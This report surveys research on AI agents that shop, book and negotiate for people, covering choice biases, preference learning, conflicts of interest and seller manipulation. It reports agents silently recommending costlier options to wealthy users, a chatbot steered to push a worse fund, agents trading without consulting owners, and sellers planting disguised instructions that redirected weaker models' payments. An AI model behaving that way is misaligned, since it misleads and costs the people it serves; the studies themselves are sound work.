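The product a household gets depends on which model it uses. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models did so about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. A household that had been happy with its agent's choices could therefore start getting different products after an update, even though neither its tastes nor the shop had changed.

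These effects persist in newer models. In a later poster on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. A product's position still affected its chances of being chosen, in ways that differed between models. "Sponsored" badges still lowered those chances, and endorsements from the shop still raised them.

However, a page with eight products gives an agent little opportunity to search longer than a person would. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions, in which five models chose which listings to inspect, with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people do. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern that people don't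 show.

A product's position affected the agents' final choices mainly when the models used little reasoning effort (the computing a model does before it answers). Every model that neglected products in the middle did so less at higher effort. This fits Visa's finding that the expensive models passed more often. It also suggests that a free agent running on minimal computing could shop noticeably worse than the same model on a paid plan.

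### Paying more after taking advice

All these experiments used simulated money. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave people real money but tested advice, not full delegation. Each of the 265 participants had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

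People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The chatbot that steered users had the largest effect, raising spending by more than one euro on average, or roughly 7% of the budget. The products' Amazon ratings differed little between the groups. Chatbot users also found the task harder and reported less trust, so convenience doesn't explain the extra spending.

Zac and Gal attribute this mostly to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, whereas the chatbots pointed people to well-known brands, which often charge more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, it described a more expensive shirt as an investment that would last longer.

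Star ratings are a crude measure of a T-shirt's quality, and some participants may have valued the brand. But they had a reason to care about price because they kept any money they saved. If the shirts were equally good, the advice cost them the full difference in price, and they also spent extra effort.

The result doesn't directly apply to full delegation. An agent that buys the T-shirt itself has nobody to persuade, so warm language wouldn't matter. But it may search in the same way and find the same brands, with no one to object that €14 is too much for a T-shirt. Full delegation would, however, have spared the participants a task they found harder than searching. The experiment also covered only a low shopping budget and a single kind of product, about which a chatbot has little expertise to offer. Its advice might be more useful to someone choosing a laptop.

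### People and agents on the same task

A few studies have given people and AI models the same shopping problems. The most demanding is *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It includes 145 shopping questions, many with eight or more requirements, and lists of real products that meet all of them. It also includes 48 questions that contain a hazard, such as using a metal container in a microwave. Shopping experts, trained annotators and AI systems answered the questions.

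| | Share of recommended products that were right | Share of right products found | Hazards handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 77.1% |
| Annotators | 39.4% | 20.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 17.7% | 30.9% | 37.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

The AI systems found about as many of the right products as the experts did, but also many more wrong ones. These errors matter more under full delegation, where the agent may buy a wrong product, than when an assistant only advises and a user with time to check can discard the wrong ones.

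The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Tou and colleagues removed questions that most of the AI systems answered correctly, but didn't remove questions that people found easy. The people also took longer, and the researchers excluded only answers that took experts over an hour or annotators over two. Few shoppers are experts. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

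*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people who each made 50 choices between two similar products. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product if they saw it first, 5 points if it had a higher rating, 9.4 if it had a lower price and 9.9 if it came with a nudge such as "This product is a best seller!" The models often reacted 3 to 10 times as strongly, and some effects exceeded 90 points. If the instructions mentioned a tight budget, the models treated it almost like a hard rule.

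This measures how easily something sways the chooser, not how well it chooses. If two products have the same rating and the user has stated no preferences, always picking the cheaper one is sensible, and the people's weak response to price looks more like inattention, which fifty choices in a row on a research website could cause. Reacting strongly to the order of the products or to a line about best sellers is harder to defend.

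A difference in tasks may explain why the results also seem to conflict with Wadi and Ma's finding that position affects agents less than people. Wadi and Ma measured which listings the agents opened, where it helps to keep looking through the list, while the agents in the other study had only two products to look at.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people with agents playing customers on the same shopping tasks. The agents completed the tasks but mostly chose different products from the people, and 45% of their picks were duplicates, compared with 23% of the people's. The products that agents keep choosing may suit a household with ordinary tastes, but a household with unusual tastes has to tell the agent about them.

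None of these studies had ordinary buyers delegate a purchase to an agent, use the product and compare it with one they had chosen themselves, so neither Visa's 57% nor the wider search that Wadi and Ma observed can establish whether agents shop better or worse than people. An agent's errors matter more for some purchases than others. Someone who can state every requirement in a sentence and return the product for free loses little when an agent fails one time in five. Someone buying a heater for a child's bedroom has much more reason to check the choice, since the AI systems in the ByteDance study mishandled more than 60% of the hazards.

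## Can an assistant learn what its user wants?

A traveller asks an assistant to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The assistant buys a non-refundable ticket that is $100 cheaper than the next one but adds 15 hours of waiting at an airport. If the traveller's time is worth $18 an hour, the added wait takes $270 worth of time to save $100.

The example, apart from the numbers, comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* by Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang. The assistant in it has no conflict of interest and follows its instructions exactly, so the whole loss is preference error. People who book their own flights rarely have to say that they dislike long layovers, because they see the layover and pick another flight.

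Adding "no long layovers" would fix this booking, but the next cheapest flight might land at three in the morning or leave from a different airport. The assistant could ask about such preferences, though many shopping agents ask too few questions. Or it could look at flights the traveller has booked before.

### Past choices or written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested both sources of information on choices between lotteries, such as a guaranteed sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. Few of these choices have a right answer, because people differ in how much risk they like.

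Each of the 267 people in the analysis made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI agent, with those choices still on the screen. They had to spend at least a minute on the instructions, and they had a reason to write them well because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new but similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the old ones, and another from the instructions.

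| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be chance. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided the questions were informative. With two easy questions, the agent reached only 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

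The third row suggests that words can convey a taste for risk about as well as choices do, but that people have trouble putting it into words. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the human ones, which averaged 239 characters. But when the researchers repeated this with GPT-5.4, its instructions predicted no better than people's own.

The averages combine very different results for different people. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Instructions did worst for people whose choices don't follow a simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a certain sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. Standard theory treats the two choices as the same because the second divides both chances by four. Many people still reverse their preference, and few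 could explain the pattern to an assistant. Among people who showed no such reversals, past choices and instructions worked about equally well.

People picked the better source for themselves no more often than chance, so asking users which one they prefer doesn't help much. An assistant could instead set aside a few of the user's past choices and check which source predicts them better.

### What a 74% match means for the user

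An agent that matches 74% of a person's choices isn't necessarily wrong about the other 26%, because people get tired, misread numbers or change their minds. Suppose someone picks the option they really prefer with probability *r*, the assistant picks it with probability *a*, and their slips are unrelated. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

match rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

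The match rate alone can't show how well an assistant chooses. If *r* is 80%, even a perfect assistant would match only 80% of the person's choices. A match rate of 74% then means that *a* is 90%, so the assistant chooses better than the person does. If the person never slips, the same match rate means that the assistant gets 26% of the choices wrong.

It also counts every mismatch equally, so booking a flight with a 15-hour layover would count the same as a minor mistake. The agent that saw past choices correctly predicted the answers to 99% of the easy questions but only 69% of the hard ones. In the hard questions, the two lotteries mostly paid similar amounts on average, so a wrong choice usually costs little.

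As the first row shows, an assistant can get 65% right by treating its user as a typical person. Learning about the individual added at most nine percentage points. Lotteries probably understate how much there is to learn about a user, since a few numbers describe them completely. A household's taste in food is harder to summarise, and its past orders are messier evidence than 13 careful choices because they include purchases for other people, such as coffee for a guest.

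### What fills the gap when the user says little

An assistant that knows nothing about its user has to choose using its model's default trade-offs. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults for hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They gave three models 240 pairs of rooms in Hong Kong, told them to decide for the user, and varied the view, floor, price and four other features. Some pairs offered a better room at a higher price, so the models' choices showed how much they would pay for each feature. That amount is the feature's influence on the choice divided by the influence of one extra dollar.

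| Extra price per night for | Hotel guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$771 | HK$264 | HK$116 | HK$511 |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$437 | HK$849 | HK$1,349 | HK$1,874 |
| Free cancellation | HK$122 | HK$439 | HK$712 | HK$1,616 |

The figures for guests come from an earlier study of a single hotel, and Reusens and colleagues use them for comparison, not as correct answers. Still, a guest with average tastes would be worse off accepting these defaults. If a room with club access costs HK$800 more than the same room without it, Gemini would tend to choose the room with access. The guest values that access at HK$437, and so would overpay by HK$363, or about US$47, a night.

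When the researchers cut the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description, the models would pay only about half as much for it. Adding a sentence about beautiful boats and sunsets nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for the harbour view and more than quadrupled what the other two models would pay. The default therefore depends partly on how the listing is worded.

Telling an assistant a little about its user can make its choices worse. The researchers told the models that the user was a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". Gemini then chose the cheapest room every time, and the other two did so more than 95% of the time. Prices differed in steps of HK$400, about US$52, so a real student might often have done the same. But a student whose plans could change might well pay for free cancellation, which Gemini ignored completely, much as the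 flight assistant ignored the layover.

Gemini's choices implied that it would pay more than HK$90,000 a night for club access when the user was on a business trip at the company's expense. No room in the experiment cost over HK$3,200, so the figure means that price had almost no effect on its choices. The wording of the description encouraged this, because it stated that the company paid for everything. An employee who has to justify the bill afterwards would want price to matter more than that, but less than if they were paying themselves.

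Smaller models had no sensible defaults. Several mostly picked the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) adds that models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, which may leave many users who say little about their preferences with similar purchases.

### Some people instruct an agent better than others

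If users need to tell an assistant more about what they want, the benefit of delegating depends on how well they can express it. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with a negotiation over a used Toyota Camry. Participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would bargain for them against other participants' agents, once as buyer and once as seller. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. A sale at $19,000 would therefore gain the buyer $3,000 and the seller $1,000.

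The agents' deals varied at least as much as deals people negotiated directly with each other, and perhaps more, even though the agents were built on the same model. Participants' tastes shouldn't have mattered, because everyone had the same goal of earning a larger bonus through a larger gain. Participants could also run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

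Some of the variation in the deals was due to chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But the wording of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%. The agents knew nothing about the writers, so those characteristics could affect the deals only through what people wrote. Using better models made little difference.

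Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". Some of what they measured may be knowledge of bargaining, because a good negotiator knows what to put in the instructions. But it can't all be that, because *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that gender and personality sometimes predicted agents' results in the opposite direction from the results of people negotiating for themselves. A person who haggles well may therefore still write poor instructions. Someone might also tell an agent to be ruthless without expecting warmth to help, yet *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was associated with better results on every main measure in more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

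An interview may reduce these differences, because the user no longer has to think of the questions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Their answers became the instructions for the agents, which then traded belongings on their behalf. An interview also takes time, which is easier to justify for a year of grocery orders than for one bag of coffee.

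### Searching everything with an imperfect copy

An assistant with an imperfect idea of its user's tastes still has a large advantage because it can look at far more options than the user can. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) asks whether this makes up for the assistant's errors. The paper is mainly about dating services that let AI copies of their users meet each other, but Liang also applies its model to buying a home.

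Each home is a point in a space with one dimension for every attribute the family cares about, such as light, noise or the feel of the kitchen. The family wants a home as close as possible to its ideal, which is at the centre, and the worst homes are at a distance of 1. It can visit a few homes at random and judge each one exactly, or it can describe its ideal to an AI system that searches any number of homes but represents both the ideal and every home with random errors.

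With a single attribute, the best of *m* visited homes is on average 1/(*m* + 1) from the ideal. An AI system with unlimited homes to search will always find one that looks perfect, but a home can look perfect because the errors cancel out its faults. If the typical error in each picture is 0.05, the chosen home is on average about 0.056 from the ideal. A person who visits 17 homes does very slightly better, with an average distance of 1/18.

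Liang proves that some finite number of visits beats unlimited search with errors, however many attributes there are. Two visits suffice when there are enough attributes. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates, two visits beat the search once there were about 150 attributes.

This sounds like a crushing defeat for the assistant, but with that many attributes nobody finds a good home. The formula behind the 1/(*m* + 1) result extends to more dimensions, and gives these average distances for a family that judges every home perfectly:

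| Homes the family judges | 1 attribute | 10 attributes | 150 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.990 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.977 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.937 |

With 150 attributes, almost every home is about equally far from the ideal, because each falls short on different attributes. A second visit improves the result by only 0.003, and the AI system does worse because it improves the result by even less.

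It gains so little partly because of how the model treats errors. Adding attributes doesn't make the homes more different overall, so they differ less on each attribute, while the error per attribute stays the same. With 150 attributes and the errors used in the simulation, the typical error on an attribute is nearly three times the typical gap between a home and the ideal. A system that judged each attribute more accurately would do much better, and Liang shows that, for any fixed number of attributes, the distance approaches zero as the errors do. The model also assumes that the family judges perfectly, whereas a real family might miss signs of damp when visiting on a sunny day.

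The theorem matters less when a few attributes determine the choice or predict the other attributes. For coffee, the roast, price and bag size may be nearly enough to choose by, so an assistant that compares hundreds of bags has an advantage. Choosing a home or a babysitter is closer to the case Liang has in mind.

Families often combine the two methods by filtering listings online and then visiting a few. Liang suspects that this helps little when there are very many attributes, because the shortlist would be hardly better than a random one. But that assumes the system's uncertainty is the same for every attribute. Software can read the price and the number of bedrooms almost without error, so it can safely use them to rule out homes and let the family judge the light and the kitchen.

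Others are more hopeful about complex matches. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay co-written with Imas, argues that using AI to draw out people's preferences improves matches in markets like dating. Manning and Horton found that when the market in a job application game was congested, participants preferred matches made by a language model to simpler alternatives. Both are compatible with Liang's proof, because an assistant can do worse than a few careful meetings and still do better than the crude filters people would otherwise use.

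### Learning from choices the user regrets

All of this aims to copy or predict the user's own choices, but people sometimes do things they wish they hadn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. An assistant that reorders whatever the household finishes fastest would act like that host.

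Their model describes someone watching videos on an online platform. The person has a considered side, which decides whether watching is worthwhile, and an impulsive side, which sometimes starts the next video before the considered side can object. Each video is worth *v* on average until the considered side has had enough, and nothing after that. Watching it also uses up time that would have been worth *W*. After each video, the considered side still wants more with probability *q*, and the impulsive side carries on regardless with probability *p*. If the person visits the platform at all, then on average

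videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the videos that the person wanted to watch, and the second covers those that followed. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and the platform can change its videos in two ways:

| | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
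| Videos that hold interest for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes raise viewing from six videos to nine. One makes the person better off and the other removes most of the benefit, but a platform that measures only the number of videos can't tell them apart. If it keeps making videos harder to stop watching, viewing keeps rising until *p* passes about 0.83, when a visit does more harm than good and the person abruptly quits. The platform in this model has no conflict of interest. It tries to make its users happy and assumes that they are happy if they watch more.

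Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's considered side as the person's real ones. This is disputable, because someone who enjoys crisps and feels a little guilty afterwards may not be making a mistake. They also don't argue for banning crisps. A sensible host would learn which foods cause the problem and keep refilling the salad freely. The host needs information besides how much people eat to do this.

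The user can simply tell the assistant what they want, such as no more than two bags of crisps a week. Delegation suits this sort of goal rather well, because the user can set the limit when they aren't hungry, and hunger won't affect how the assistant applies it. But stated goals can also be wrong, because people tend to describe the tastes they would like to have. A household that asks for more kale may throw most of it away. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to follow the stated limit for the few things the user names, rely on past orders for everything else, and ask the user if the kale keeps getting thrown away.

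Current models settle such conflicts differently. Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's instructions and their past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Past choices were right slightly more often in these cases, but nobody in the experiment was trying to break a habit. If this difference carries over to groceries, a household that asks for two bags of crisps a week but usually buys five could get two from one assistant and five from another.

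## What happens when providers, sellers and other assistants pursue their own interests?

A user asks an AI agent for the most affordable flight to Chicago. An agent that knows nothing about the user recommends a $91 economy ticket. Another, which can read the user's inbox, opens three emails about money and recommends a $601 business-class seat, although the $91 ticket is still on sale.

In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues studied what AI agents do with personal information, testing 13 models in about 325,000 trials. They invented 32 users, all called Alex. Half were wealthy and half were short of money, with jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods balanced across the two groups. Each agent searched the same 200 flights, 200 health plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, all at fixed prices, and recommended five. Because the two groups made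 the same requests, a difference in the average price of the recommended options could come only from what the agent had learned about Alex.

| Extra cost of the options recommended to wealthy users | Flight | Health insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid answers |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
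| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Priyanshu and colleagues say they prompted the agents to act in the user's best interest, though they also call the instructions neutral. They did not tell the agents to consider wealth, yet eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with usable results. Most of the difference came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users rather than cheaper ones to poorer users. Compared with the choices of an agent given no information about the user, the recommended health plans cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer ones.

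A higher price doesn't necessarily make the user worse off. Someone with plenty of money may gladly pay $198 to avoid changing planes, and might be annoyed by an assistant that never offered the choice. The agents' tendency to give wealthy users insurance plans with lower deductibles is harder to defend, because a person with large savings can more easily pay a high deductible and so needs that protection less.

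### When the user asks for the cheapest option

The clearest test is a request for the cheapest flight, because the assistant doesn't have to guess how much comfort the user wants. Given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had passed over a cheaper flight. Setting a dollar limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

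Hiding some of the information reduced the gap less reliably. When the agents worked from Alex's ten emails instead of a profile, the gap for flights shrank to about a third of its size on average. But when Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, the gap was $248, compared with $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and in 97% of trials it opened the two emails about money first. Blocking the financial part of the profile nearly eliminated the gap, but blocking the part about Alex's job did not, and it raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month.

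A real inbox would be harder to clean up than a profile with five entries, since bank notices, payslips and receipts are all clues to what the owner can afford. But real people are rarely as clearly rich or poor as these invented ones, which may have exaggerated the effect. A user booking a flight can state a maximum price in a few seconds, without sorting the inbox.

This behaviour is better described as preference error than as "adversarial delegation", the term Priyanshu and colleagues use, because nobody in the experiment earned anything from the expensive tickets. The agents mistook a sign of wealth for a wish to spend. A provider that earned a commission on each ticket would have less reason to correct the error.

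### Who pays for the assistant?

Whoever supplies the assistant may have a conflict of interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from one shop to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform lends to its customers. A shop's own agent needs little setup and can use the shop's data on stock and returns. It can also steer customers towards products that earn the shop more. Even without steering, it may never mention that another shop sells the same kettle for $10 less.

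An agent from an independent provider can compare shops if they let it in, but the provider needs income too. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some agents will be free and supported by advertising, as search engines are, or come bundled with phones or delivery services. One of these researchers works for Amazon, which runs a shop and blocks some outside agents.

A free assistant can cost more than a paid one. The shopper in the earlier grocery example spends up to $150 a week on groceries and pays $4.62 a week for the assistant. If a free assistant steered the shopper towards products that were 3% more expensive and no better, it would cost the shopper up to $4.50 a week, nearly as much as the fee. The shopper would see the fee on a bank statement but would have to compare prices to notice the 3%.

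### A chatbot told to promote one fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measures how much a conflict of interest can change people's choices. The researchers needed a choice with a right answer, so they offered people two funds that followed the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. One took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

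The better fund depends on the size of the contribution. Before any growth, a contribution of 50 units becomes 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 in the first fund and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 in the second. A contribution of 100 becomes 89.18 in the first and 91.18 in the second. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units. Growth multiplies both results by the same factor, so it doesn't change which fund is better.

Participants first decided how much to contribute in each of six periods, then saw the fees and chose one of two funds for real money. Some chose alone. Others had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one fund, picked at random. In other groups the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the participant chose a particular fund.

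| Share who chose the better fund | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Paid adviser without training | 80% | 49% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on its instructions. It was more persuasive than the untrained advisers in both directions. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that group was small.

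The model gave bad advice even though it could identify the better fund. When the researchers asked the same model which fund was better, without telling it to promote either, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests. The bad advice also misled people who weren't already confused. Among those who contributed at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund when deciding alone, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the other one.

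These figures allow a rough estimate of how biased a chatbot must be before people choose better without one. If it promotes the better fund with probability *q*, the share of good choices is 0.87*q* + 0.34(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 64% reached without a chatbot only when *q* is above about 0.56. A chatbot that promotes whichever fund pays for the placement, and is right half of the time by luck, would therefore leave people slightly worse off than no chatbot. The difference between a neutral and a steered assistant would be larger under full delegation. The neutral one would choose the better fund about 99% of the time and the steered one would always buy the fund it promotes, whereas about a third of the people who received bad advice still chose the better fund.

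### Why disclosure did not help

Participants who used the "bank's" chatbot followed its advice just as closely, even though they knew that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice. They couldn't correct for the bank's bias, because they knew neither its direction nor its size. Distrusting the chatbot altogether would have meant losing its help in the half of cases where its advice was good.

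More specific labels may not be much more effective. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which persuasive chatbots led people to pick more sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Users' ratings were only a weak sign of bad advice. On a five-point scale, people rated the neutral-looking chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A regulator with thousands of ratings might detect this gap, but an individual user could not.

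Greubel and colleagues suggest checking the recommendations directly. If two products offer the same benefits and one always leaves the customer with less money, a firm shouldn't recommend that one without recording a reason that applies to that customer. They note that EU rules already ban firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better, and they want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to how firms program their software. Such a check would work well for index funds but not for televisions, since one television rarely matches or beats another on price and every feature.

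### Bargaining against a stronger model

An assistant with no conflict of interest can still get its user a bad deal if the other side has a better assistant. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, without telling the participants. The 69 employees each had $100 to spend, and Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

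Goods changed hands in only one market, where every agent was an Opus model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the people they represented, and one employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned. The comparison of models relies on the mixed markets, where the deals were simulated.

The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable, since half of the items sold for $12 or less. In the real market, participants averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, the two effects add up to about $14 a person, which equals 46 minutes if time is valued at 30 cents a minute.

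The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Haiku at 4.06 and deals made by Opus at 4.05. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. This may partly be because price wasn't what mattered most to them, since someone who wanted to clear a cupboard may not mind getting $9 instead of $12 for a lamp. But users who don't notice that their negotiator is weak can't be expected to replace it on their own.

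A higher price helps the seller at the buyer's expense. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated effects nearly cancel out, and the price rises by only 23 cents. Each side still has a reason to pay for the stronger model, even though neither gains much on price once both have it. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, which could be a benefit if the extra deals moved unwanted belongings to people who valued them. But some of those deals might otherwise have gone to Haiku users.

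In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain more aggressively made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. This seems to contradict the car negotiations Imas and colleagues studied, where the wording of instructions mattered a lot and better models mattered little. This may be because the interviews in Project Deal evened out differences in how well people instruct an agent. Anthropic also examined only whether the instructions were aggressive, not their wording as a whole.

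Anthropic studied volunteers from its own staff and compared only its own models. Colleagues who will meet in the office to exchange the items probably bargain more gently than strangers. The company also sells access to these models, so it has an interest in showing that stronger models get better results.

### How sellers can win over an assistant

In most purchases, the seller is a business that can study how assistants choose and adapt accordingly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. In the larger version, 100 AI assistants acted for customers and 300 AI agents acted for restaurants or building contractors. The assistants could search listings, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

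A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. If the dish costs $11 on average, having the whole request met is worth twice that, $22. If an assistant finds a suitable restaurant that charges $10, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer gets no value from the meal and loses the $10.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches, but the assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves. The leading commercial models still did better than simply buying the cheapest matching menu without checking the other requirements, so asking questions was worthwhile.

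Longer lists of search results made the assistants' choices worse. Going from three results to a hundred cut the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but that didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses fills the assistant's working memory and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first.

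The models accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models, although position did affect agents' choices in the mock shop described earlier. Accepting the first offer costs the customer nothing if later ones are no better, but an assistant has to wait for those offers to compare them. If three restaurants' prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12, the first offer averages $10 and the cheapest of the three averages $9, so always accepting the first costs the customer an extra $1 a meal on average.

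When an assistant favors fast replies, a restaurant that answers within a second can win customers from one that cooks better or charges less. If most customers used such assistants, restaurants would gain more from faster software than from better food.

Some sellers may lie. In the simulation, businesses used false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to sway, and disguised instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so today's may resist better. But dishonest sellers can also improve their methods, which the simulation didn't capture because its businesses didn't learn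 from experience.

### Why buyers can't tell good assistants from bad

Competition would solve many of these problems if users could tell good assistants from bad ones and switched to the good ones. But a shopper never sees the better offers an assistant missed. In Project Deal, users with the weaker model saw real prices and still couldn't tell that their assistant was worse.

When buyers can't tell good assistants from bad ones, the bad ones can drive out the good. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. In an invented example, a good assistant costs $18 a month to provide and is worth $25 to its user, while a bad one costs $5 and is worth $7. If half of the assistants are good, buyers will pay at most the average value of $16. Providers of good assistants then lose at least $2 a month on each user, so they leave the market and only the bad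 assistants remain. Conflicts of interest make this worse, because a provider that takes money from sellers can charge its users less.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people behave in a market of AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether to approve a loan. They could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers assumed that people deciding alone would be right about 55% of the time. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

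Some participants knew nothing about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which every good system had earned, but so had a third of the bad ones, much as a product can do well on a published benchmark and badly in use. The design implies these chances of a correct answer:

| Bad systems out of ten | Delegating to any system | Delegating to one with a high accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% |
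| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% |

Participants without labels should have delegated when only three systems were bad and answered for themselves otherwise. Instead they delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. They learned only slightly over the 30 rounds, even though they found out after each one whether the answer was right, feedback that most shoppers never get.

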